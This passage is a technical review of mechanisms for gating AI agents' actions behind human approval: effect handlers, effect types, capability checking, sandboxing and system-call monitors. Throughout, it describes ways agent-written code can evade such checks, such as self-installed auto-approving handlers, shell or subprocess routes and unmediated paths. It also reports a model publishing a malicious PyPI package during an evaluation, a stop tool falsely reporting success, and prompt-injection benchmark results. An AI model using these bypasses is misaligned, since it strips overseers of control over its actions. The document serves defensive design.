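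A wrapper can even provide the other responses. The Polymer system, which has no continuations, rewrites a Java program's compiled code so that each call to a listed sensitive method first goes to a policy. The policy can ignore the call, allow it, run some other code and then reconsider, supply a return value in place of the call, raise an exception, or halt the program. These options are enough to approve, simulate or refuse a payment. To edit one, the policy can make its own payment and return that receipt in place of the original call. Bauer and colleagues tested Polymer on an existing email program, so interception without continuations can work in real software.

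Wang's Python design is also closer to a set of wrappers than to full handlers. Its clauses receive the arguments but no continuation, and the script resumes automatically when a clause returns. The search task that ran about ten times faster was to combine four numbers to make 24, with a language model proposing and scoring the steps. Running the model calls in parallel cut the time on three inputs from 413–465 seconds to 34–37 seconds, with no change to the script. Wang reports an average speed-up of 10.88 times, although the times listed for the three inputs give speed-ups of 11.2 to 13.4 times. The experiment is good evidence that separating a script from its handlers is practical, but it does not show a benefit from continuations.

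Continuations matter when the handler does something with `k` other than call it immediately. For human approval, the most useful option is to store it. A blocking wrapper must keep its call open until the manager answers, which ties up a thread (a separate line of execution within the program) for each waiting run. A handler can instead put `k` in a table next to the proposed payment and return control to the harness, which can do other work. In Yu (2025), *Evaluate the Stack Management in Effect Handlers using the libseff C Library*, continuations are ordinary values that a program can store in data structures and pass between functions. With the continuations stored, the manager could review the pending payments from fifty runs on one screen and answer them in any order. Each payment would come from a different run, because a script that pays suppliers one after another does not reach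 the second payment until the harness has resumed it from the first.

Coroutines, which are functions that can pause and resume, can store a paused run much as effect handlers do. The C library that Yu tested implements its handlers with coroutine objects, each of which holds the paused function's stack and the point where it stopped. A programmer whose language has coroutines but no effect handlers can therefore build an approval step that waits without blocking. With either method, the paused run is lost if the process stops, unless the harness can save it as bytes.

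A wrapper usually refuses a call by raising an exception. This leaves the program in control, and model-written code may well catch the exception and try the payment another way. Polymer's alternative is to halt the whole program. By dropping the continuation, a handler can stop only the code inside its block and return to the harness, without running the model's error-handling code. This suits a firm refusal, though it skips any clean-up that the error-handling code would have done. A manager who only wants changes may prefer the exception, because the program can then void the ledger entry.

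Resuming the continuation more than once would let the manager see what comes after the payment before deciding on it:

```
pay(payee, amount), k ->
    plan = handle k(sample_receipt) with preview
    if manager_approves(payee, amount, plan):
        k(pay(payee, amount))
    else:
        "payment refused"
```

The first call to `k` is a rehearsal. The `preview` handler catches the later operations, answers them with made-up results, and returns a list of them, so the manager sees that approval will also send an email. The second call runs the operations for real. If the script contained several payments, the continuation would also bring back the approval handler, which would interrupt the rehearsal to ask about the next payment. The handler would therefore need a separate mode for rehearsals. Calling `k` twice also requires a language that allows multi-shot continuations. OCaml does not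 allow them, and Wang notes that Python cannot support them without changes to its runtime. A harness in either language could get a similar preview by running the whole program beforehand with every operation simulated, so previews are a weaker reason to adopt handlers than the ability to store paused runs.

The extra power of continuations makes code harder to check. De Vilhena and Pottier studied a library for computing derivatives whose implementation with handlers fits on a page. They found it far from obvious why such code works, and proved it correct using a logic designed for programs with handlers. They also found very few earlier proofs about such programs. An approval handler can be much simpler than their library, but a security mechanism should be small enough to analyse completely. A company that doesn't need to store, drop or repeat continuations is therefore better off with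 the wrapper.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Both wrappers and handlers are run-time monitors, meaning that they intercept a program's actions as it runs. Some policies are beyond any monitor of this kind, however well its author writes it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that see a program's steps one at a time and can respond only by halting it. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. For a rule `P`, a run so far `τ` and any further steps `σ`, a safety property has to satisfy this condition:

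```
if τ breaks P, then τ followed by σ also breaks P
```

Later events cannot repair a violation. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, so that the monitor has a point at which to halt.

"No payment without the manager's approval" is a safety property. Approving a payment after it has gone out does not undo the violation, and the monitor can halt the program just before an unapproved payment. "Every approved payment eventually goes out" is not a safety property, because a payment that has not gone out yet still might. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. An approval gate therefore cannot fix agents that get permission and then fail to finish the job.

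A monitor cannot enforce a deadline such as "The manager answers within 48 hours", because halting the program does not stop the clock. The deadline is still a safety property, since a missed deadline stays missed. A handler can instead enforce the rule that no payment goes out on a late approval, by canceling the payment when the time is up. Schneider's results also depend on complete mediation and a tamper-proof monitor, so the harness has to keep the handler's code and records where model-written code cannot change them.

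When several halting monitors run on the same program, they enforce all their policies, because each can only rule out more runs. Handlers that can change or answer operations lack this guarantee, so their order matters.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied what a monitor gains if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. They called such a monitor an edit automaton. They require a monitor to let through only runs that obey the policy and to preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it. If preserving meaning requires the monitor to pass on each action of an obedient program before looking at the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then suppressing and inserting add nothing, and the monitor can still enforce only safety properties. If the monitor's output only has to be equivalent to the original run, an edit automaton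 can enforce any property that a computer can check on a single finite run. It holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy, then releases them together.

Their example is a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes apples, the automaton holds back that action. If payment for the same number follows at once, it releases both. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and abandons the sale. The same method would help with the invoice, where the company wants the ledger entry and the payment to happen together or not at all. The monitor would hold back `record_invoice` until the manager approved the payment, so a refusal would leave no entry in the ledger.

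`record_invoice` returns a value, but the model behind edit automata doesn't include results. Even a program that reads some input and prints it falls outside that model, as Ligatti and Reddy point out. In *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (2010), they proposed monitors that must answer each action before the program can take another. In one of their examples, an approval gate, a program asks to shut down the computer, and the monitor asks the user to confirm and passes on the request only if the user agrees. Such monitors are more powerful than those that can only halt a program. In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (2009), Reddy showed that they can enforce every safety property and some others. They are weaker than edit automata because they cannot wait to see what the program does next before they answer.

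An effect handler faces the same constraint if the program is to continue. To hold back the ledger entry and still reach the payment, it has to resume the program with some value for `entry`. It could supply a placeholder and fill in the real number later. Wang's handlers do this to run model calls in parallel. They return an object that stands for a pending result, and the script waits for the result only when it needs it. In the invoice program, only the email uses `entry`, and it comes after the payment, so the handler could record the invoice once the manager has approved. If the program instead printed the ledger number on the payment order, the handler would need a real number before the manager could approve the order, so a placeholder would not help.

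## Checking before the run that no call escapes the handler

A run-time monitor can stop only the calls that reach it. If line 40 of the model's program contacts the bank directly, an approval handler for `pay` never receives that call, and a test run may miss it by ending before line 40. A compiler can look for such calls before the program starts by using effect types, which include in each function's type a list of the operations it may request.

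### What the list contains

For the invoice program, the compiler builds the list line by line. The notation `! {...}` means "may request these operations":

```
record_invoice(supplier, 4200)          ! {record_invoice}
pay(supplier, 4200)                     ! {pay}
send_email(supplier, entry, receipt)    ! {send_email}
the whole program                       ! {record_invoice, pay, send_email}
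```

The list covers everything the program might do, so it includes a payment in a branch that never runs. In the systems that *Abstracting Effect Systems for Algebraic Effect Handlers* reviews, the compiler may always lengthen a list, for instance to give both branches of an `if` the same one. It may shorten a list only at a handler, because operations handled there don't propagate further. If the list for a complete program is empty, every operation the program performs has a handler, a property called effect safety.

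A handler's own code may also perform operations, and these join the list. Tan and colleagues use a rule of this form in ETAS, where `s` is the list for the program inside the handler:

```
handle program with H    ! (s − operations H answers) ∪ operations H performs
```

The approval handler for the invoice program removes `pay` from the list, but its clause then performs the real `pay`, which puts it back. The list is the same with and without the handler, so it does not show whether the manager is asked to approve payments. The company can fix this by giving the bank's operation a separate name, such as `transfer`. The handler then answers `pay` by performing `transfer`, and the harness accepts a program from the model only if its list contains nothing beyond `record_invoice`, `pay` and `send_email`. The compiler rejects any program that calls `transfer` directly, however deeply the call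 is nested.

This has to work for functions that take other functions as arguments. A helper `for_each(invoices, f)` requests whatever `f` requests, and its author cannot know what that will be. *Koka* (2014), which describes a language of the same name, handles this with a variable that stands for the unknown part of the list:

```
for_each : (invoices, f : invoice → () ! e) → () ! e
```

When the model passes in a function that pays an invoice, the compiler replaces `e` with `{pay}`. It can usually infer these lists, so the model does not have to write them.

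Effect safety requires every operation to have a handler, but not necessarily the manager's. If the model's program handles `confirm` itself and always returns yes, `confirm` drops off the list of unhandled operations, just as it would after a genuine answer. A write can disappear from the list in the same way.

### Simulated writes and the second list

In the main example that Tan and colleagues give, one agent reviews a code change and proposes a patch, a person approves it, and a function applies it to the repository. In simplified notation, the function is:

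```
apply(p):
    if request_approval(p):
        write(p)
```

The list of effects for `apply` is `{request_approval, write}`. To preview the workflow, a developer can run it inside a dry-run handler, which answers `write` without changing any files and removes it from the list. If someone later moves the write ahead of the approval request, neither the preview's list nor the list for `apply` changes, because the lists don't record order. A developer could also add a write inside a dry-run handler to the reviewing agent, which should only read, and the agent's list would still be `{read}`. The compiler would report an error if the developer later removed the handler, but until then a colleague reading the function's type could not tell that the agent attempts writes.

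Attempts in a simulation matter because simulations are sometimes less isolated than people think. Tan and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic reported, in which testers told the model Claude Mythos 5 that it was working offline. A configuration error had left the public internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, where it affected outside users.

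ETAS therefore keeps two descriptions of each function. The first is the ordinary list of operations that escape to the caller. The second is a summary of every request in the order it may occur, and handlers cannot remove anything from it. The compiler builds both at once:

| Program | Escaping operations | Request summary |
|---|---|---|
| one operation | that operation | that operation |
| one step, then another | both lists combined | first summary, then second |
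| an `if` with two branches | both lists combined | either summary |
| a program inside a handler | handled operations removed, the handler's own added | all the program's requests kept, with the handler's own mixed in |

If `g` stands for an approval request and `w` for a write, the summary of `apply` is `g` followed by either nothing or `w`. The dry-run handler catches `w`, so `w` is no longer among the operations that escape, but it stays in the summary. A contract that allows the reviewing agent only to read will therefore reject even a simulated write.

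### The approval rule as an automaton

An ETAS contract can state that an approval request must come before any write. It permits these sequences, or traces, where the star means "any number of times, including none":

```
the empty trace,   or   g (g or w)*
```

A trace may be empty, because a program that does nothing breaks no rule. Otherwise it must begin with `g`, and any mix of approval requests and writes may follow. The contract allows only the operations it names, so a version for the invoice program would also have to name the ledger entry and the email.

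The compiler turns the contract into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one request at a time and remembers only which state it is in:

| State | After `g` | After `w` |
|---|---|---|
| start | asked | rejected |
| asked | asked | asked |
| rejected | rejected | rejected |

Three short traces show how it behaves:

```
gw :   start → asked → asked                permitted
wg :   start → rejected → rejected          refused
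gww:   start → asked → asked → asked        permitted
```

In `wg`, the approval request comes too late, and no later request leads out of the rejected state. This makes the rule a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor can enforce it.

The compiler can often determine before the run whether a program obeys the contract. It runs the automaton on every trace that the summary allows and collects their final states. For `apply`, the traces `g` and `gw` both end in "asked", so the function obeys the contract and needs no monitor for it. If every trace ends in "rejected", the compiler refuses the program. If one branch asks and then writes, and another writes and then asks, the program can end in either state. The compiler accepts such a program but runs the automaton alongside it, to halt the program if it takes the branch that writes first.

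### A request for approval is not approval

The automaton's middle state is "asked", and the manager's answer plays no part in it. This program ignores the answer and still obeys the contract:

```
apply(p):
    request_approval(p)
    write(p)
```

In the original version, the `if` tests the Boolean answer and skips the write after a refusal. A refusal therefore prevents the write only if whoever wrote the program included the test, which the contract does not require. A model writing the program might leave the test out.

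The trace `gww` shows a second gap in the contract, because one request permits any number of writes. An automaton that returned to "start" after each write would require a new request before the next one. ETAS's contract notation cannot express this rule, because its clauses only allow operations, forbid them, or require one kind to come before another, and a second write satisfies every such clause that the first one did. The contract also tracks only the names of operations, so a program could ask about one patch and apply another.

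Because ETAS keeps handled requests in the trace, it exposes simulated writes but also counts simulated approvals. If the model's program installs its own handler for `request_approval` that always returns yes, ETAS records the `g` regardless of which handler responded, so the write that follows satisfies the contract.

The last safeguard is a check in the harness, which Tan and colleagues call the host. When the program requests an operation, the automaton checks the order first. If no handler inside the program answers the operation, it goes to the harness, which confirms that the function declared it and then evaluates a test called `grant`. This test receives the operation's actual arguments and the history of the run. The harness also keeps a record of its grants, separate from the approval requests. It can therefore refuse a write that nobody approved, a patch that differs from the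 approved one, or a second use of the same approval. A refusal halts the program before anything commits.

`grant` is ordinary trusted code that the harness's author has to write, much like the wrapper around `pay`. That code, not the type system, has to establish whether the manager said yes and to which payment. The types check that every write comes after some request and appears in the function's declared list, so a developer can catch a misplaced call while editing the program.

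### What the proofs and tests cover

Tan and colleagues prove several theorems about Core ETAS, a small formal version of the language. One shows that the summaries are accurate, meaning that in any run the requests made so far are the beginning of some trace in the summary, and only operations on the escaping list can commit. Another shows that every run obeys its contract, and that removing the monitor is harmless if the compiler has already proved that the program complies. A third shows that handlers cannot erase a request from the trace or cause a commit that skips the checks on order, declared operations and `grant`.

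The theorems assume complete mediation, which means that every tool the model selects runs through a checked call and that the operations the harness carries out have no effects beyond the declared ones. If a tool declared as `read` also deletes a temporary file, the theorems still hold for the declared effects but don't cover the deletion.

ETAS also requires a handler either to resume the program once, as its last step, or to return without resuming it. This prevents the handler from paying twice by resuming twice, but also from storing the continuation in a table while the manager decides. A two-day wait would have to happen inside the harness's approval operation, which blocks much as a wrapper does.

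For the safety test, the researchers used part of a coding agent written in ETAS, a controller that decides which files to read or search. They ran it through 10 scripted scenarios, with fixed text in place of a live model's replies. Four scenarios finished normally and six stopped where they should have. Local handlers answered all 19 requests correctly: 12 to the model, 5 to read files and 2 to search. None of these was an approval request or a write, so the approval rule was tested separately, on six short programs called compiler fixtures. The compiler accepted the two valid ones, including a dry run, and rejected four with deliberate faults:

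- a write with no approval request
- a write placed before its approval request
- a simulated write in a component that should only read
- an unhandled write in a function that declared no effects

A test this small can show that the prototype implements its intended rules. The third fixture is the most informative, because an ordinary effect type would have let it through. But the researchers chose every case and scripted every reply, so the results do not give a failure rate for programs that models write or show how well the compiler resists deliberate attempts to bypass it. The proof also does not match the compiler exactly. The formal rules could have left the fault in the third fixture for a run-time monitor to catch, but the compiler's more precise analysis rejected it outright.

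The step from contract to automaton has been tested much more heavily. A separate Python program built automata for 384 contracts and compared each one with a direct reading of the rules on all 1,093 traces of up to six requests. The two agreed in all 419,712 comparisons.

### Tracking capabilities in Scala

Instead of listing operations, a compiler can track the values that make them possible. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built a system called TACIT on Scala 3, a general-purpose language. The agent submits Scala code, and TACIT runs it only if it compiles. To pay an invoice, a program would need a capability, here a value called `bank`, and the type of every function would record which capabilities the function can reach:

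```
() => bank.pay(supplier, 4200)     has type   () ->{bank} Receipt
() => 4200 * 2                     has type   () -> Int
```

The part in braces is the capture set. The second function has none, so it cannot pay anyone, write a file or contact a server, and a manager doesn't need to look at it.

TACIT grants capabilities for a limited stretch of code. To read files, a program calls a function with a folder name and a block of code, and it receives the file-system capability only inside that block. The compiler rejects code that would carry the capability out, for example by returning a function that uses it later. An approval gate could work the same way, by asking the manager and then supplying `bank` to one block. The program could still pay twice within the block, because a capture set records which capabilities code can reach, not how often it uses them. The harness would have to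 make `bank` expire after one payment.

All this fails if code can disguise a capability, for instance by converting it to a type with no capture set. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in safe mode, which bans unchecked conversions and reflection (code that inspects and manipulates the program itself). Scala's *Safe Mode* explains that such features are sometimes useful but should be unavailable to agent-generated code that nobody has reviewed. Scala added the mode as an experimental feature in version 3.8.3. It depends on capture checking, which Scala's documentation still calls "highly experimental and unstable".

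Odersky and colleagues were mainly concerned with leaks. TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`. Code can transform the contents only with functions that have an empty capture set, and if it prints them, the agent receives asterisks while the user sees the real text. The researchers gave agents a project with a folder of secrets and 12 ordinary tasks. They paired each task with 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or while posing as someone with authority.

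With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks were among the 11 malicious requests. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's gap comes partly from their setup, since Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

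The agent's model never receives the wrapped secrets as readable text, which makes the perfect security score less surprising. The score is still evidence that the library and compiler work as intended under attack. The comparison with MiniMax shows how much security would otherwise depend on the choice of model. The trials did not involve human approval.

### Approval as a type in Haskell

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell, in which a function's type states whether it may have effects. In the paper's system, ELBA, a developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt and a set of permitted functions, and specifies the type of the result. The model writes a program, and Haskell's type checker checks it against that type. If the program passes, ELBA runs it; otherwise, ELBA sends the error back to the model for another attempt. If the developer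 specifies a plain whole number, the program can only calculate. If a user then asks for the server's files to be deleted before a factorial is computed, the type checker rejects any program that tries to do so, because code that deletes files has a different type.

Developers can define types that allow only certain effects. In the paper's running example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and the only way to get one is to fetch it from DBLP. The model's code can sort and filter these values but cannot create new ones.

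The same pattern would suit the invoice, with a manager in place of the database:

```
ask_manager :: Payment -> PayIO (Maybe (Approved Payment))
pay         :: Approved Payment -> PayIO Receipt
```

`PayIO` marks code that may use these two functions and has no other effects. `Maybe` means that `ask_manager` returns either an approved payment or nothing. The program cannot call `pay` after a refusal, since it has no approved payment to pass in, and it cannot raise the amount, since the amount is sealed inside the approved value. These restrictions close two of the gaps in the ETAS contract before the program runs. The program could still pass the same approved value to `pay` twice. Zhou and colleagues suggest that linear types, which limit how often a program may use a value, could provide one-time authorisations, but they have not built this.

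Delegation works better here than in frameworks where a subagent starts with its own approval settings. The model's program can start a subagent by calling `agent` again, and Haskell infers the subagent's type from where the call appears, so a subagent started inside `PayIO` code is bound by `PayIO`. The parent can give it a stricter type but not a looser one.

The soundness theorem states that any guarantee Haskell's types give for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. To prove it, Zhou and colleagues replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the reply and runs it. That function has the same type and the same visible effects, so the existing guarantees carry over. The result holds for any model, however badly behaved, but it guarantees no more than Haskell's own checking does.

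Standard Haskell has ways around its type checks, including a function that hides effects inside apparently harmless code. ELBA's designers rely on a restricted mode of GHC, Haskell's main compiler, that excludes them. According to GHC's guide to the mode, *Safe Haskell*, it makes types trustworthy enough for developers to build their own sandbox, but does not provide a way to run untrusted code directly. Its upkeep is a concern. *Safe Haskell?*, a message on a Haskell mailing list, called it unclear which of the promised guarantees the compiler upholds, and pointed to an open problem with a function that converts any type to any other. In *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, a contributor argued that the project should either drop the mode or invest in serious work on it, and called the status quo "terrible". A company that relies on types for approval also has to trust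 the compiler, which is much too large to analyze completely, as Anderson requires.

### Whether models can write such programs

Older results gave reason for doubt. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-5 passed 42 percent of programming tasks in Haskell and 52 percent in Scala, and that models' code in functional languages often did not compile. In *TypePilot* (2025), none of the models tested could reliably write code that compiled in Stainless, a subset of Scala for verified programs. The models kept using ordinary Scala features that the subset lacks, and they could make the same mistake in safe mode.

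Agents have had far less trouble. In customer-service tasks, Odersky and colleagues found that between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of Scala snippets needed another attempt, depending on the model and task type, and one or two retries usually fixed them. Zhou and colleagues recorded 0.13 retries per run in Haskell, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model never produced a program that passed. These programs are short and mostly call a handful of functions described in the prompt, and the model can read the compiler's error message before trying again.

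Writing typed code did not make the agents noticeably less capable either. On the customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 software repair tasks, MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 with TACIT and 130 without it. The functions in the customer-service tasks take and return plain data, so these results are better evidence about typed Scala than about handling capabilities.

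In some tests, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL, an earlier defence in which the model plans the whole program before it reads any untrusted data. Both systems blocked nearly every injection in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for such attacks. Odersky and colleagues describe the two as comparable in usefulness, although with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks in all four domains, including 53 percent of office tasks compared with CaMeL's 81 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the results were mixed, and TACIT completed 64 percent of travel tasks compared with CaMeL's 1 percent.

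A strict policy costs much more than the typed code does. Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack, with a policy that lowers an agent's privileges once it has read untrusted text. The benchmark's own attacks failed against all four models even without the policy, so the researchers simulated a worst case by making any subagent that read an injection carry out the attacker's instructions. They ran 735 trials for each model and setting:

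| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The agents wrote type-checked Haskell in both settings, so the loss of 23 to 33 percentage points comes from the policy. Most of the policy's checks also happen while the program runs, because the library that tracks untrusted data raises an error when the program reaches the forbidden step. Without attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks under the policy and CaMeL completed 4 to 6 under its own policy, but ELBA took about three times as long.

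Many of the blocked actions were legitimate, and the invoice payment would probably be among them. The agent has to read an outside supplier's document before it can pay, and a policy that treats whatever follows from outside text as untrusted would block the payment every time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such policies can safely reduce the number of approvals in systems with human oversight. Actions that pass the policy go ahead, and a person decides on the rest, so the manager would be asked about the payment but not about every ledger lookup before it.

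## Actions that language-level interception misses

Effect handlers and type checkers work only on code that has to go through their language. Suppose the harness in the invoice example also lets the model run shell commands, and the model writes this:

```
entry = record_invoice(supplier, 4200)
run_shell("python reconcile.py")
```

A handler for `run_shell` receives one operation, with a line of text as its argument. That line may run a script that reads the ledger, rewrites it, deletes last year's records and connects to the bank. None of these actions is an operation in the model's program, so the effect type lists `run_shell` but not these actions. If the script pays the supplier itself, the handler for `pay` never runs.

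The same gap appears wherever a program hands work to something outside the language. A native library, which is machine code the program calls directly, can open files without performing an operation. A subprocess is a separate program, so the handler's block does not enclose it. A remote service acts on its own computers. If the bank treats a payment order as the first of a monthly series, the handler still receives only one `pay`. A second agent, started by the first, chooses its own actions.

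Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this limit in TACIT. Once an agent's code starts an external process, the type system guarantees only what the list of permitted commands provides. They advise keeping that list short and adding a sandbox where security is critical. Even a short list needs care, because one of their examples of a safe command, Scala's build tool `sbt`, runs code from the project it builds. Libraries also require trust, because a library author can mark a module as safe, which exempts it from safe mode's restrictions, and must then ensure that it has no untracked effects.

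Commercial coding agents have the same weakness. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that a check in one tool did not cover other routes to the same action.

Outside processes also make an agent harder to stop. Dropping a continuation ends the program, but a process it has already started may keep running. Li and colleagues saw this with Claude Code's tool for stopping background tasks, which reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its process correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background tasks. In the same set of tests, subagents could write outside the workspace exactly when their parents could, in all 45 runs. This is safer than the fault in Goose, where the child ran with fewer restrictions than its parent, but delegating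 a small job did not narrow the agent's access.

### How much one request should cover

A manager who has to approve `python reconcile.py` cannot tell what it will do without reading the script and everything it calls. Programs act on files, processes and networks through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the manager had to approve each system call instead, there would be too many to review. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that checks these calls while an agent fixes software bugs. The monitor made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. At five seconds each, a person would need 39 hours to make them, for a task that takes the agent about a minute.

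The smallest requests are also hard to judge. The payment looks very different depending on where the check sits:

| Place of the check | What the request contains |
|---|---|
| Shell tool | `python reconcile.py` |
| Handler for `pay` | the supplier and 4,200 dollars |
| Network proxy | a web request to the bank, with its contents |
| System calls | a connection to a numerical address |

Installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can look identical at the level of system calls, because encryption hides the contents of the traffic. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the contents, but for a bank payment, the payee and amount may still be hard to extract from the bank's own message format.

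A manager can make a sensible decision about `pay(supplier, 4200)`, so approval should happen at the level of that call. The layers beneath it must block any payment made another way.

### Code with no access of its own

An ordinary Python script can open any file its user can open. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning power that code has because it is running. One way to remove it is to run the model's code in an interpreter or language that starts with no access and receives only what the harness supplies.

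Like TACIT, *LACUNA* (2026) uses Scala's capture checking. The developer leaves a hole in a program for the model to fill, and capture checking limits the generated code to the capabilities in scope at that point.

WebAssembly, a format for compiled code, offers a similar restriction without depending on the source language's types. The code can reach the outside only through functions its host provides. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) uses it to run agents inside Anima OS, an experimental operating system. The agent's code can call 18 host functions, and the ones with side effects go through a gateway in the kernel. Son puts the gateway there because a check that runs in the same process as the agent's code has no more privilege than that code, and so cannot reliably restrain it.

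### Counting the paths

Tan and colleagues assume complete mediation in their theorems about ETAS. Son tries to measure it with a test program inside Anima OS. The program lists the direct paths from an agent to the rest of the system and records which ones the gateway checks. It also submits a dangerous call as a dry run to confirm that the gateway refuses it.

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Unchecked gap |
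|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths in the fourth column either only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The six in the last column reach protected resources, and Son has put off closing them until a later version. Son has also withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, of 100 percent mediation across 123 paths.

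Excluding the ten harmless paths, 43 of the remaining 49 are covered by the gateway, or 88 percent. This percentage is a poor measure of safety, since an agent needs only one open path to get around the gateway. The list of six gaps is more useful, because developers can use it to decide what to fix and users can see which actions they shouldn't rely on the gateway for. The count includes only the paths Son knew to include, and it holds only if neither the kernel nor the WebAssembly compiler has a bug that lets code escape.

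An interceptor can still wrongly allow or block an action that it checks. On 101 tool calls that Son labelled as dangerous or harmless, the gateway allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. The gateway relies mostly on a language model to classify calls. Without that model, the remaining rules caught only 10 of the dangerous calls.

### Why a guarantee needs isolation

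Even a check that never makes a mistake guarantees little if the agent can act without going through it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) examines this problem for a very strict check. With each tool call, the agent must send a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock runs the call only after checking that the proof is correct.

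One of their contracts sets a budget `B`. The Airlock keeps a ledger, and writes down the limit of each payment before it asks the payment provider to issue it. For each payment `j`, let `a_j` be the amount actually charged, `u_j` the limit that the provider issued, and `r_j` the limit in the ledger. The guarantee rests on two conditions:

```
a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j              for every payment j
r_1 + r_2 + ... ≤ B
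```

Summing the first line over all payments shows that the total charged is at most the ledger's total, which the second line keeps within the budget `B`. So to make a new payment of up to `q`, the agent only has to prove that the ledger's total plus `q` is at most `B`.

Suppose the budget is 5,000 dollars and the ledger contains the 4,200-dollar invoice. If the agent also has the company's bank password and pays someone 1,000 dollars directly, the charges come to 5,200 dollars while the ledger still shows 4,200. Every proof the Airlock accepted was correct, but the company has overspent. The first condition has failed because the direct payment is a charge with no ledger entry.

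Ciliberto and colleagues assume isolation, meaning that the agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock runs. They make this assumption because the agent might otherwise make payments of any size on its own. The Airlock then could not prove that any proposed call would stay within the budget, and it would have to refuse them all. The usual way to isolate an agent is to run it in a sandbox that has no access to credentials and no network route, except perhaps to the model's provider.

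Isolation also means the company can examine its tools and services once, and the guarantee then holds for any agent, including a hostile one. Isolation is sufficient for this but not necessary, because an agent can keep direct access to a service if every possible use of that access respects the contract. This might be true of a service that only reports exchange rates. Isolating the agent doesn't control anyone else, so a payment provider that charges more than the limit it issued will still break the budget.

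### Checking system calls

An invoice agent can manage without a shell, but a coding agent has to run tests, install packages and start programs that nobody listed in advance. AgentBouncer is for agents of this kind. The tools run in a container, and the Linux kernel passes their file, network and process requests to AgentBouncer before carrying them out. AgentBouncer handles each request as follows:

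1. If its language model has already ruled on the same request during this run, it repeats that decision.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a match in a list of 60 permitted patterns, such as running standard system programs.
3. If there is no match, it looks for an earlier permission that covers the whole folder or web address.
4. If none of these applies, the language model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it.

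The list settled 96.69 percent of requests and the stored decisions another 3.28 percent, which left 7.8 requests per task for the model. A refused request returns a permission error, and the program often continues without failing. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something during 3.42 percent of legitimate tool calls, but only 0.25 percent of them failed as a result.

Joos and Pradel tested it on 340 attacks. They combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering an attack: through the prompt, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, or the code of the project itself. The agent had a real bug to fix at the same time. They compared AgentBouncer with defences that work at other levels:

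| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| A model checks the initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| A model checks each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| A model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| A monitor kills processes after harmful events | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

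The fourth row shows how little a tool call reveals about its effects. The model in that test could stop most attacks only by refusing most tool calls, so the agent fixed almost nothing. The monitor in the sixth row observed the effects but reacted after they had happened, and 24 attacks did their full damage before it killed the process. AgentBouncer does better because it observes an effect while there is still time to prevent it, but it slowed the agent from 60 to 108 seconds per task.

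Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of steps that did not look harmful on their own. When the researchers removed the language model and refused everything outside the permitted list, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.2 percent of the bugs.

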